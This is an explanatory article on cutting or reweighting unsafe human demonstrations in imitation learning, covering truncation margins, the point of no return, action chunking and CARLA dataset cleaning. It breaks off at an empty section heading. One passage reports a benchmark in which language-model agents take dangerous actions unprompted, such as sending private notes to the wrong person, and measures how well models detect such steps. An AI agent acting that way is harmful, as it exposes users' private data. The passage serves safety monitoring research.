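# Cutting unsafe human demonstrations short before harm in imitation learning

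## Unsafe demonstrations and the ways to edit them

Imitation learning methods use recordings of a task to train a machine to do it. A person drives a car, or moves a robot arm with a joystick, while a computer stores the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm fits a rule to the recordings, and that rule then controls the car or arm by itself. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

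People sometimes make dangerous mistakes while recording demonstrations, and those mistakes end up in the training data. One remedy is to edit the recordings before training. An engineer can discard a whole recording, cut it off before the harm, remove only the unsafe segment, or keep everything and give the unsafe segment less weight. These edits differ in how much safe experience they lose and how much someone must know about a recording to make them.

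### Behavior cloning

The state $s_t$ is the machine's situation at time step $t$, such as a car's position, speed and camera image. The action $a_t$ is what the demonstrator does at that step, such as turning the wheel by some angle. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded as training data. The demonstrator can be a person or a program. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) counts scripted controllers and previously trained policies as experts too. This matters for reading the evidence because a program makes different mistakes from a tired person. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the rule produced by training, which assigns a probability to each action in each state, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.

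Behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning. It pools the steps of all $N$ demonstrations into $M$ state–action pairs and looks for the parameters that minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $T_i$ is the length of demonstration $i$. A term is small when the policy gives high probability to the action the demonstrator took, and large when it gives that action low probability. For continuous actions such as steering angles, a common substitute is the squared distance between the predicted action and the demonstrated one.

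### Why a cloned policy repeats mistakes

This loss does not depend on how an episode turned out, so steering into a barrier at one step counts as much as steering around it. If 100 demonstrations pass through the same state, and the demonstrator brakes in 70 and accelerates into a collision in 30, matching those frequencies minimizes the loss. A well-fitted policy therefore accelerates in that state 30% of the time.

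Squared error also fails when demonstrations disagree because, as *Physical AI* points out, it favors the mean action. If 70 drivers steer ten degrees to the left around an obstacle and 30 carry straight on, the policy steers seven degrees to the left, which no driver did and which may hit the obstacle. Absolute error favors the median, which is the safe ten degrees here only because most of the drivers steered around the obstacle. If most had carelessly carried straight on, the policy would too, and it would hit the obstacle.

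The problem came up as early as around 1990, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained ALVINN, a small neural network, to steer a converted van from about five minutes of a human driver's steering. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that the driver's momentary steering errors ended up in the training set. The set held 200 road scenes, and in each cycle 15 new scenes replaced 15 old ones. Pomerleau discarded the ten scenes the network already fitted best, so that long straight roads would not crowd out the curves. That rule alone would have let badly fitted scenes accumulate, including the driver's errors, so he picked the other five at random. This crude edit worked without labels marking which scenes were mistakes.

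ALVINN also had a problem that arises even when the demonstrator drives well. A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back from the edge. When the network drives, it will sometimes stray a little, into a state for which it has no example. Its next prediction is then likely to be worse, which takes the van further from anything in the recordings, and the errors compound. Textbooks call this covariate shift, meaning that the states the policy meets differ from those in its training data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the primary obstacles to trustworthy deployment of cloned policies. Pomerleau created the missing examples in software by shifting each camera image sideways to make 14 more and correcting the steering direction for each.

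Covariate shift limits what any edit can do. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) stress in *SAFE-GIL* that even flawless demonstrations do not guarantee a safe policy, because the policy's own small errors can lead it toward danger. Deleting data may make this worse, since the recordings that come close to an accident are often the ones that show how to steer away from it.

### Cost, budget and the harmful action

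Editing out the unsafe part requires a definition of unsafe. The usual one attaches a cost $c_t \geq 0$ to every step, for instance 1 while the car is touching something and 0 otherwise, and adds the costs up over the episode:

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t .$$

The budget $\kappa$ is the largest total that still counts as safe. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to a widely used collection of more than 75,000 trajectories across 38 simulated tasks, produced by trained software agents rather than people. Researchers usually report results on such tasks as normalized cost, the policy's cost divided by the budget (plus a tiny constant in case the budget is zero). A value above 1 marks an unsafe policy, a convention that *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also follows.

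Under this definition, a safe episode can still contain unsafe steps. With a budget of ten, an episode with three steps of contact counts as safe, and those three steps go into training with the rest. For a policy, Liu and colleagues compare the budget with the expected cost over many episodes, so a policy can stay within the budget on average while some episodes far exceed it.

Cost also records when harm shows up, which may be some time after the mistake that led to it. A driver who fails to brake at step 150 may hit the car in front at step 160 despite doing everything right in between. The harmful action is the one that causes the violation or makes it unavoidable, here the failure to brake. The collision only dates it approximately. (The last moment at which some available action would still avoid the harm is the point of no return.)

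A simulator can compute costs automatically. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) note in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that many real settings have no cost function, and they work instead from a single safe-or-unsafe label on each segment of a trajectory. For recordings of real people, somebody usually has to watch and judge, so the choice between edits depends partly on the effort of labeling.

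### Four edits and the labels they need

All four edits fit into one formula. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, a method for sorting demonstrations by ordinary robot users, write the cloning loss with one weight per trajectory and then with one weight per segment. Giving every single step its own weight covers the remaining cases:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} w_{i,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

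Ordinary behavior cloning sets every $w_{i,t}$ to 1. A weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the step.

Whole-trajectory filtering gives every step of a demonstration the same weight, 1 if the episode was safe and 0 if it was not. It needs only one safe-or-unsafe label per episode, which is often available without extra work. For example, the operator knows the arm knocked the glass over, even if nobody noted when. On the simulated benchmarks this edit is called BC-Safe, and *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) describes the resulting policies as safe but relatively low in reward.

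How much data the rule discards can depend on small details of what counts as harm. *RE4* (2026) added a fixed post to a simulated task with 200 demonstrations of a robot picking up a can and placing it. With the top of the post at 0.98 meters, 22.5% of the demonstrations became invalid; at 1.06 meters, 72.5% did. The researchers chose 1.03 meters, which ruled out 98 of the 200, although most of the motion in a rejected demonstration may have been good.

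Truncation keeps only the beginning of a demonstration, up to a safety margin of $m$ steps before the harm. If the harm in demonstration $i$ is labeled at step $h_i$, the weight is 1 for $t \leq h_i - m$ and 0 afterwards. The margin is needed because the harmful action usually comes before the recorded harm and because people mark times imprecisely. It should be long enough to remove the harmful action but not so long that it deletes good driving.

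The right place to cut depends on what the data are for. *WorldGuide* (2026) cuts failed episodes two action chunks (blocks of consecutive actions that a policy predicts at once) after the annotated start of the failure. Its data are a robot's own attempts at a task, not human demonstrations, and its training method compares failures with successes, so the data must include the failure. The cut is meant to remove the long string of repeated attempts that tends to follow.

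Segment removal sets the weight to 0 between a start $b_i$ and an end $e_i$ and keeps the data on both sides. It needs two times per incident, and the end is harder to judge because somebody has to decide when the demonstrator was back in control. Its advantage is that it keeps the recovery. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot demonstration with a failed grasp followed by a successful one, where only the failed grasp should be removed. Segments can also come from the structure of the task. Sojib and colleagues divide each demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a mug or closing a drawer, and drop a preset number of the worst subtasks across the whole dataset. This avoids marking start and end times by hand, but it deletes a whole subtask even when the slip was brief.

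Reweighting can give a step any non-negative weight, so every step needs a score. Scoring thousands of steps by hand is impractical, so a model normally does it. Zhang and colleagues train a model to estimate how far the task advanced during a two-second window from the window's first and last frames. They score each window by subtracting the predicted progress from the elapsed time, then spread the scores over individual steps. They use the scores for removal, deleting every step above a threshold, but the same scores could serve as graded weights.

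A score like this is somewhat suspect as a guide to safety because it measures lack of progress. A dropped object will probably register, but a driver who speeds through a gap with centimeters to spare makes more progress than one who slows down for a pedestrian.

### Editing data and filtering actions

"Filtering" can also refer to a run-time safety filter, which leaves the training data unchanged and acts during deployment, replacing the policy's action with a safer one when a violation is near. Ciftci and colleagues observe that such filters work with any policy, however it was produced, but are hard to build when the machine has only camera images as input. The filters also leave the underlying policy unchanged. An engineer can combine them with edits to the training data, which change the policy itself but offer no protection once the machine is running.

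### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 100 demonstrations of 200 steps each. In 30 of them, something harmful happens at step 160, but the demonstrator recovers by step 170 and finishes the task. Truncation with a 20-step margin cuts each of these 30 demonstrations off after step 140, while segment removal deletes only steps 141 to 170.

| Edit | Label needed | Steps kept | Demonstrations covering steps 1–140 | Steps 141–170 | Steps 171–200 |
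|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole-trajectory filtering | One bit per episode | 14,000 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Truncation | Time of harm | 18,200 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Segment removal | Start and end times | 19,100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Reweighting | Score per step | 20,000, of which 900 at reduced weight | 100 | 70, plus 30 at reduced weight | 100 |

Truncation keeps the first 140 steps of each of the 30 unsafe episodes, a total of 4,200 steps that whole-trajectory filtering discards. How useful these steps are depends on why the episodes became unsafe. If the 30 demonstrators were merely careless, their approach to the danger looks like everyone else's, and the other 70 demonstrations probably cover it well enough. If they had harder starting positions, the 4,200 steps may be the only record of those positions in the dataset.

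Segment removal keeps another 900 steps, the final 30 from each bad episode. These steps begin after an accident, so they help mainly if the policy is likely to reach a similar state.

Reweighting reduces the influence of unsafe steps but doesn't eliminate it. If the 900 bad steps get a weight of 0.1, then in the earlier state where 70 demonstrators braked and 30 accelerated, the 30 count as three. The policy that minimizes the loss then accelerates 3 times in 73, or about 4% of the time, down from 30%. That rate could be acceptable if the risk is scuffing a drawer, but clearly not if it is hitting a pedestrian. The argument for reweighting is that scores are often wrong, and giving a good step a low weight does less damage than deleting it.

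Every edit leaves the same 70 clean demonstrations of steps 141 to 170, because deleting bad examples of a dangerous passage doesn't add good ones. Truncation also reduces the data for the rest of the task. Only 70 demonstrations continue past step 140, and the steps after that point fall from 30% of the training steps to 23%. If the 30 failures had a common cause, such as a wet road, the truncated dataset contains the first 140 steps of each wet-road drive, 4,200 steps in all, but no examples of what to do on a wet road after step 140.

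## What a cut changes in the learned policy

A cloned policy imitates the state–action pairs that remain after editing, so the effect of a cut depends on which pairs it removes and why. A short calculation covers the main cases, assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reproduce any pattern in them. Real policies will therefore only approximate the results.

### The action distribution after a cut

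Let $\pi_D(a\mid s)$ be the frequency with which the demonstrators take action $a$ in state $s$, and let $K_t$ be 1 if the edit keeps step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The cloned policy $\hat\pi$ matches the action frequencies among the kept steps. By Bayes' rule,

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=P(a_t=a\mid s_t=s,\,K_t=1)=\pi_D(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(K_t=1\mid s,a)}{P(K_t=1\mid s)}.$$

The fraction is the chance of keeping a step with this state and action, divided by the chance of keeping a step with this state and any action. An action becomes more common in the clone if the edit keeps its steps more often than average for that state.

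Suppose first that the cut depends only on the past. For example, an engineer might keep the first 150 steps of every drive, or end each recording when the car first leaves its lane. The action at step $t$ then doesn't affect whether step $t$ is kept, so the fraction is 1 and the cut doesn't change the action distribution at retained states. Such a cut can't make the clone safer in those states.

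An exception occurs when the recorded state leaves out something that influenced the action, such as who was driving. Careless drivers leave their lane more often, so after this cut the later steps come mostly from careful drivers, and the clone learns to drive more carefully at those steps. Russo (2026) makes a related point in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, that data from a mixture of policies may require a state that includes the whole history.

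Now suppose the engineer knows which actions are harmful and removes exactly those. If $U(s)$ is the set of harmful actions in state $s$, the others keep their relative frequencies and scale up to fill the gap:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_D(a\mid s)}{1-\pi_D(U(s)\mid s)}\quad\text{for } a\notin U(s).$$

Suppose 50 of 100 drivers brake, 20 steer around the obstacle and 30 accelerate into it. After the edit removes the 30 accelerations, the clone brakes 71% of the time and steers around the obstacle 29% of the time. This is the best result an edit can give, but it requires at least one driver who acted safely. If all 100 accelerated, the edit leaves no data for that state.

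Usually the engineer knows only when the harm occurred, and cuts $m$ steps before it. Whether a step survives now depends on what happened later. Let $q_m(s,a)$ be the probability that harm follows less than $m$ steps after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\bar q_m(s)$ be its average over the demonstrators' actions. For steps before any harm,

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_D(a\mid s)\,\frac{1-q_m(s,a)}{1-\bar q_m(s)}.$$

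Truncation removes an action that always leads to harm within the margin, but an action that leads to harm one time in ten loses only a tenth of its weight before rescaling. Making the margin as long as the episode turns truncation into whole-trajectory filtering, which also leaves occasionally harmful actions with most of their weight.

### Risks that happened to end well

Suppose 100 drivers come up behind a slow truck before a blind bend. Sixty wait behind it and arrive safely. The other 40 overtake, and 4 of them crash. Removing the 4 crashes leaves 96 recordings, of which 36 show overtaking. The clone then overtakes 37.5% of the time instead of 40%, and its crash rate falls from 4% to 3.75%.

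Russo analyzes this kind of filtering and calls it success conditioning. The clone copies the successful drivers' actions but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck" that went with them. Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, and gives a formula for the gain from changing the policy in a single state. The relative gain equals the squared coefficient of variation of the success rate across actions (the standard deviation divided by the mean, squared). Here the success rates are 90% for overtaking and 100% for waiting, with a weighted mean of 96% and a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. The relative gain is therefore about 0.26%, which matches the rise from 96% to 96.25%.

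The formula implies that filtering has little effect when accidents are rare. If overtaking caused a crash only one time in a thousand, the filter would lower the overtaking rate from 40% to 39.98%. Repeating the process helps, but slowly. With the original one-in-ten risk, an engineer who collected fresh drives from each new clone and filtered them again would need about 40 rounds to bring overtaking below 1%, and some of those drives would end in crashes.

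Filtering can also make things worse if it selects for something besides safety. Suppose the engineer keeps only the faster half of the 96 crash-free drives, and that every driver who overtook was faster than every driver who waited. Then 36 of the 48 remaining drives show overtaking, and the clone overtakes 75% of the time. Russo finds a similar reversal in a simulated choice among 100 options. Raising the score needed to count as a success helps at first, but a very high threshold favors options with volatile results and poor averages.

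More data doesn't solve the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that the data-collecting program tries equally often. The first action always yields a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles. Among the episodes with a reward of exactly 1, a third came from a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. A policy cloned from those episodes takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, even though the first action guarantees 1.

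They also prove the condition under which imitating episodes with a given outcome reliably reproduces that outcome: selecting on the outcome must leave the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. The crash filter does not meet this condition, because overtaking never leads to a crash in the filtered recordings but does one time in ten on the road.

The alternative is to label the choice instead of the outcome. ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, groups trajectories so that group membership is independent of chance events in the environment, then scores each group by its average result. In the gambling task, the best policy from ordinary outcome conditioning averaged −0.02, while ESPER's averaged the maximum of 1.0. In Connect Four, against an opponent that played partly at random, outcome conditioning scored 0.80 and ESPER scored 0.99. Programs generated all of these data,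 so the experiments don't test how well the grouping works on human driving.

In the truck example, this approach assigns the same 10% risk to all 40 overtaking maneuvers, including the 36 that ended well. Discarding all 40 recordings produces a clone that always waits, but it removes 40 recordings instead of 4. Cutting each recording just before the maneuver would still keep the driver's approach to the truck. Someone must also be able to recognize the risky choice, either from enough examples to estimate its crash rate or from knowing that overtaking before a blind bend is dangerous.

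Researchers disagree somewhat about whether imitating good outcomes helps at all. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues show in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) that labeling each episode with the outcome it reached and then imitating it doesn't necessarily improve the policy. Russo's narrower guarantee applies to a single fixed definition of success that matches the real objective, and it ignores errors from limited data. Both results seem right, and neither gives much reason to rely on outcome filtering when harm is rare.

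Luck causes similar trouble for methods that keep all the data and give the policy a label inferred from each whole recording. In an example from *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2023), the label ends up encoding whether the traffic light was red. At run time the method draws a label before it knows the light's color, so it may draw the label for driving on when the light is red. Algorithms that infer a reward from demonstrations can make a related mistake. In one of the diagnostic tasks in *DERAIL* (2020), an algorithm that mishandles chance may wrongly prefer a risky path.

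### States with no labels

Other demonstrations may still supply labels for the states that come after a cut. If none do, the loss contains no term for those states, so every behavior there fits the training data equally well. The policy's behavior then depends on how the network extrapolates from the nearest states it was trained on.

A truncated recording contains no stopping action, so it doesn't teach the policy to stop where the recording ends. A policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning always outputs some action. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that do learn when to stop, for use in environments that behave differently than in training.

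The classical theory of compounding errors indicates how much a few bad states can matter. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits in an episode of $T$ steps, and let each step cost at most 1. After one mistake the policy may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at each of up to $T$ steps. The expected number of first mistakes is at most $T\epsilon$, which gives

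$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established this quadratic growth with the length of the task.

With $T=200$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound allows 40 units of extra cost. Suppose a safe expert spends 2% of the time in states that the cut left without labels, and the policy chooses wrongly in half of them. The error rate rises to about 0.011 and the bound to about 440. Since no episode can cost more than 200, the bound is no longer informative. An engineer who measures error only on the truncated recordings would still get an error rate of 0.001.

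A better bound is available when the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replace one factor of $T$ with $u$, the most extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right after it:

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in states the learned policy visits. DAgger keeps that rate low by running the policy, asking the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, and retraining. If a mistake adds at most 5 units before the expert recovers, the example's bound falls from 40 to 1. But at the point of no return, a single wrong action makes the harm unavoidable even for the expert. $u$ can then be as large as $T$, which removes the improvement. This is consistent with *Toward the Fundamental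 Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert.

Later theory is more optimistic for discrete actions and more pessimistic for continuous ones. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid any explicit dependence on task length if the set of policies under consideration includes the expert's and the total reward doesn't grow with the length of the episode. This guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous actions such as steering angles or joint positions, according to Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They prove that errors can grow exponentially with task length for smooth, deterministic policies, even in systems where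 small disturbances die out by themselves. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations do prevent it, so a cut that narrows the range of retained states could do more damage than one would expect from the number of deleted steps.

The share of late steps lost to truncation grows quickly with the length of the task. If a demonstrator makes an error with probability $\eta$ at each step, and an engineer cuts every recording at its first error, a fraction $(1-\eta)^t$ of the recordings gets past step $t$. About 13% of recordings get past step 200 at an error rate of 1%, but only about one in 28,500 does at 5%.

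Sriraman and colleagues study such an error-prone expert without any cutting. They find that the number of recordings needed to match an error-free version of the expert grows exponentially with task length, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. The growth is only polynomial if the learner can query the same imperfect expert in states the learner reaches by itself. Their experiments use arithmetic problems, not robots, but the result suggests that when errors can't be undone, cutting them out of a fixed dataset won't supply the missing late states.

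Training on shorter recordings reduces the error from estimating a long behavior with limited data, but it adds bias because later behavior goes unsupervised. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), about language models that operate a computer terminal, derives a bound that captures this tradeoff for training on only the first $H$ steps of each trajectory. In the experiments, performance improved as $H$ increased, but the gains diminished. Those cuts were at a fixed length, whereas a safety cut is likely to hurt the learned policy more per deleted step because it deletes the steps near danger.

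### The last chance to brake

Consider a car driving at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{20^2}{2\times 8}=25\text{ m}.$$

The car travels at 20 meters per second and the camera records 10 frames a second, so the car covers 2 meters per frame. The driver never brakes, and the car hits the obstacle at frame 200. In this example, the brakes would act at once if applied, and there is no room to steer around the obstacle.

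| Frame | Distance to obstacle | Result of full braking from this frame |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 28 m | Stops 3 m short |
| 187 | 26 m | Stops 1 m short |
| 188 | 24 m | Hits the obstacle at 4 m/s |
| 199 | 2 m | Hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s |

Frame 187 is the point of no return, and the harmful action is the failure to brake there. The engineer can keep only the data up to frame 186. Cutting at frame 199, just before the visible harm, would leave 13 frames in which the driver does not brake as the obstacle gets closer. The clone would learn from those frames not to brake, which is the behavior that caused the crash.

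In this example the minimum margin is 14 frames, but no fixed number suits every recording. At 30 m/s the stopping distance is 56.25 meters and the car covers 3 meters per frame, so the last chance to brake comes at frame 181. A 14-frame margin would then keep six bad frames. Slower brakes or a slippery road would also require an earlier cut.

Frame 186 is the latest defensible cut, but probably not the best one. Every retained frame shows the car holding its speed, even 28 meters from the obstacle, so examples of braking have to come from other drivers. A policy that imitates these frames imperfectly may start braking one frame too late, and one that extrapolates from them alone will most likely keep driving.

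### Leakage through action chunks

Many robot policies predict actions in chunks, partly to limit compounding errors. Executing more actions per prediction reduces the number of separate decisions, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable without feedback.

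Action chunking complicates truncation because each training example pairs one observation with several actions. With 16-step chunks, the example that starts at frame 172 contains the actions of frames 172 to 187, including the failure to brake at frame 187. An engineer who keeps every chunk that starts by frame 186 therefore keeps 15 chunks that contain the failure. The last clean chunk starts at frame 171.

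The engineer can drop those 15 starting frames or mask the forbidden part of each chunk. For a chunk of length $k$ and a last permitted frame $c$, the masked loss is

$$-\sum_{t\le c}\;\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\mathbf{1}[t+j\le c]\,\log\pi_\theta(a_{t+j}\mid s_t),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. (For simplicity, the formula treats the actions in a chunk as separate predictions.) Masking keeps all the observations up to frame 186, but the example at frame 186 then has only one labeled action out of 16. Other demonstrations must supply the rest.

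Cutting the file at frame 186 prevents this leak but can introduce another error. If the training code fills incomplete chunks by repeating the last action, it adds more examples of holding speed in front of the obstacle, including at frame 187 and beyond.

Chunk length also matters when the policy runs. A car that executes 16 actions between observations covers 32 meters at constant speed, which is more than its stopping distance. A chunk predicted 30 meters from an obstacle must therefore include braking.

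### Computing the point of no return

For less simple systems, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis generalizes the braking calculation. It starts with a function $l(s)$ that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failures, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It then computes the closest the machine will come to failure if the controller does its best from now on and disturbances, within set limits, do their worst. In discrete time this value satisfies

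$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\,l(s),\;\max_{a}\min_{d}V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f$ gives the next state after action $a$ and disturbance $d$. The algorithm starts from $V=l$ and applies the equation repeatedly, so that danger spreads backward from the failures to the states that lead to them. States where $V$ ends up at zero or below form the backward reachable tube, from which the worst disturbances cause a failure whatever the controller does.

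If the car faces no disturbances and hasn't hit anything, $V$ is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, ignoring the small effect of discrete frames. It equals 1 meter at frame 187 and −1 meter at frame 188. This suggests a general rule of cutting each demonstration just before the first action that takes $V$ from positive to zero or below.

With disturbances included, the rule can also catch risky driving that ended well. If the worst case includes a car coming around the bend, the overtaking driver enters the tube on reaching a position where that car would make a crash unavoidable. This holds for all 40 drivers, whether or not a car came. But the result depends on the limits assumed for the disturbances, and if these are too wide, almost any driving on a two-lane road will look unrecoverable.

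Ciftci and colleagues used reachability to steer demonstrators toward danger during data collection rather than to cut recordings, but their work shows roughly how much computation the method needs. For a simulated wheeled robot with a programmed expert, they divided each of the three state dimensions, two for position and one for heading, into 101 values. This gave about a million grid points, and the calculation converged in about 17 seconds. A six-dimensional state would need about a trillion points at the same resolution. For a real quadrotor, they approximated the value with a neural network instead of using a grid.

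Both approaches need a model of how the machine moves. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns a similar value from recordings alone, by working backward from each recorded state to the one before it. This is difficult because the value requires a maximum over actions, and a recording shows only the action the demonstrator took. If the method uses just that action, it estimates whether this demonstrator went on to fail, not whether anyone could have avoided failing. For the driver who never brakes, every frame back to the start of the recording would count as doomed, and the cut rule would discard the whole demonstration.

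Tayal and colleagues reduce this pessimism with a form of regression that gives more weight to the better successor states in the data. The learned value can reflect the possibility of escaping by braking only if other drivers in the data braked from similar positions.

Learned values are also unreliable in unfamiliar states. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, therefore train a run-time safety filter to give lower safety scores to states unlike its training data. Unfamiliar states are less of a problem when cutting recordings, because the frames to be scored can be part of the training data. But states near the boundary between safe and unsafe are still hard to label. In one navigation task, Tabbara and Sibai left a band of states around the obstacle out of training, and a truncation rule has to place its cut in that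 kind of region.

### Finding the harmful action in hindsight

Someone editing recordings can watch the crash first and then search backward for the mistake, whereas a run-time filter has to judge an action before its consequences are known. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much hindsight helps, though for language-model agents that use software tools and not for robots. It contains 596 recorded runs, averaging 24 steps, in which the agent sometimes does something dangerous without any outside attack, such as sending private notes to the wrong person.

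Wang and colleagues asked language models to classify runs as safe or unsafe and scored them by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the two classes. On full runs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 80.34 out of 100. They then cut each unsafe run just after its first risky action and mixed these shortened runs with the beginnings of safe runs. On these prefixes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.35, and the best model scored 64.43. Most of the general-purpose models tended to call the prefixes safe, even though each unsafe one contained the risky action.

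Hindsight probably explains only part of the gap, because about three-quarters of the full runs were unsafe, compared with half of the prefixes. Even so, unsafe behavior seems easier to recognize once its consequences are on record.

Truncation requires locating the harmful step as well as recognizing that a run is unsafe, which is all that whole-trajectory filtering needs, and the models were much worse at locating the step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.35 at locating risky steps, compared with 89.63 for trained human evaluators, even though it had the full run and any answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. An error of three steps can also be too large when cutting a demonstration. In the braking example, a cut three frames too late would keep frames 187 to 189, including the failure to brake that made the crash unavoidable.

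## Driving data: trimming a route or discarding it

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trimmed some routes and discarded others in a dataset from the CARLA driving simulator. Their demonstrator was a rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's internal data, not a person. They recorded it driving in eight towns at two frames per second.

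They first trimmed the ends of timed-out routes, where the car had stopped. They then discarded every route with an infraction, meaning that the car collided with something, ran a red light or stop sign, left the lane or the route, or got blocked.

| Stage | Routes | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 19,105 | 3.1 million |
| After trimming stopped endings | 19,105 | 2.6 million |
| After discarding routes with infractions | 17,876 | 1.8 million |

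The second step removed 1,229 routes, about 6% of the total, but the frame count fell by 31%, or 0.8 million frames. Routes averaged 136 frames after trimming, so removing 1,229 average routes would account for only 0.17 million of those frames. To account for the whole drop, the discarded routes would have to average about 650 frames, or more than five minutes, while the surviving routes average 101. Rounding in the published figures could lower the 650 to about 530, which is still far too many.

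Longer routes offer more chances for an infraction, so the discarded routes were probably longer than average. But a sixfold difference would require a very uneven mix of route lengths. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap, and they may have applied another cleaning step they didn't describe.

How much good driving the filter threw away depends on how many frames the discarded routes held. If they held 0.8 million, and the infractions came halfway through on average, cutting each route before its infraction would have saved about 0.4 million frames and enlarged the final dataset by 22%. If they held 0.17 million, the same cuts would have enlarged it by less than 5%.

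The endings that Li and colleagues trimmed show a stationary car, so the trimming had little to do with harm. Keeping these endings would have taught the policy to stay stopped. Without them, it is readier to drive off, which may or may not be safer. Their experiments remove model inputs, such as the map or the traffic-light state, but don't vary the data cleaning, so the effects of trimming and discarding routes on the policy are unknown.

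### What infraction-free driving leaves out

A simulator's log can miss collisions. CARLA, for example, gives no penalty when another vehicle hits a stationary car, so a filter based on penalties would keep those recordings. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, removed such samples in a separate step from their dataset of about 500,000, which was again recorded from a rule-based program. They also changed the program because it sometimes crossed an intersection just ahead of an emergency vehicle, a correction that is much harder to make with human drivers.

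The cleaned dataset contained only successful driving, and the planner trained on it often kept accelerating after a collision and hit something else. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any examples of imminent collisions or their aftermath.

They found a less obvious problem in overtaking. The programmed expert pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the recordings a car that has started to turn always has a clear road. To test what the planner had learned, the researchers manually rotated the car in four scenes with oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the traffic. The expert's consistency is the main cause, but discarding failed maneuvers strengthens the same false link between turning and a clear road.

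The expert also passed very close to obstacles without touching them. No collision filter would remove these recordings, but the planner's small errors turned some near misses into scrapes. A minimum-clearance rule would remove them, but with this expert it might discard many of the available examples of driving around an obstacle.

Some cleaning rules remove data for reasons unrelated to safety. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, recorded CARLA's autopilot and kept a 30-second drive only after checking which way the car had turned. A second rule kept a five-frame window only if at least three frames had the same steering direction, which excluded some entries into turns. The loss was probably small, since a window fails only when its left, right and straight frames split two-two-one. The trained policy drove for hours without a collision on roads with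 no other traffic.

### Human driving logs

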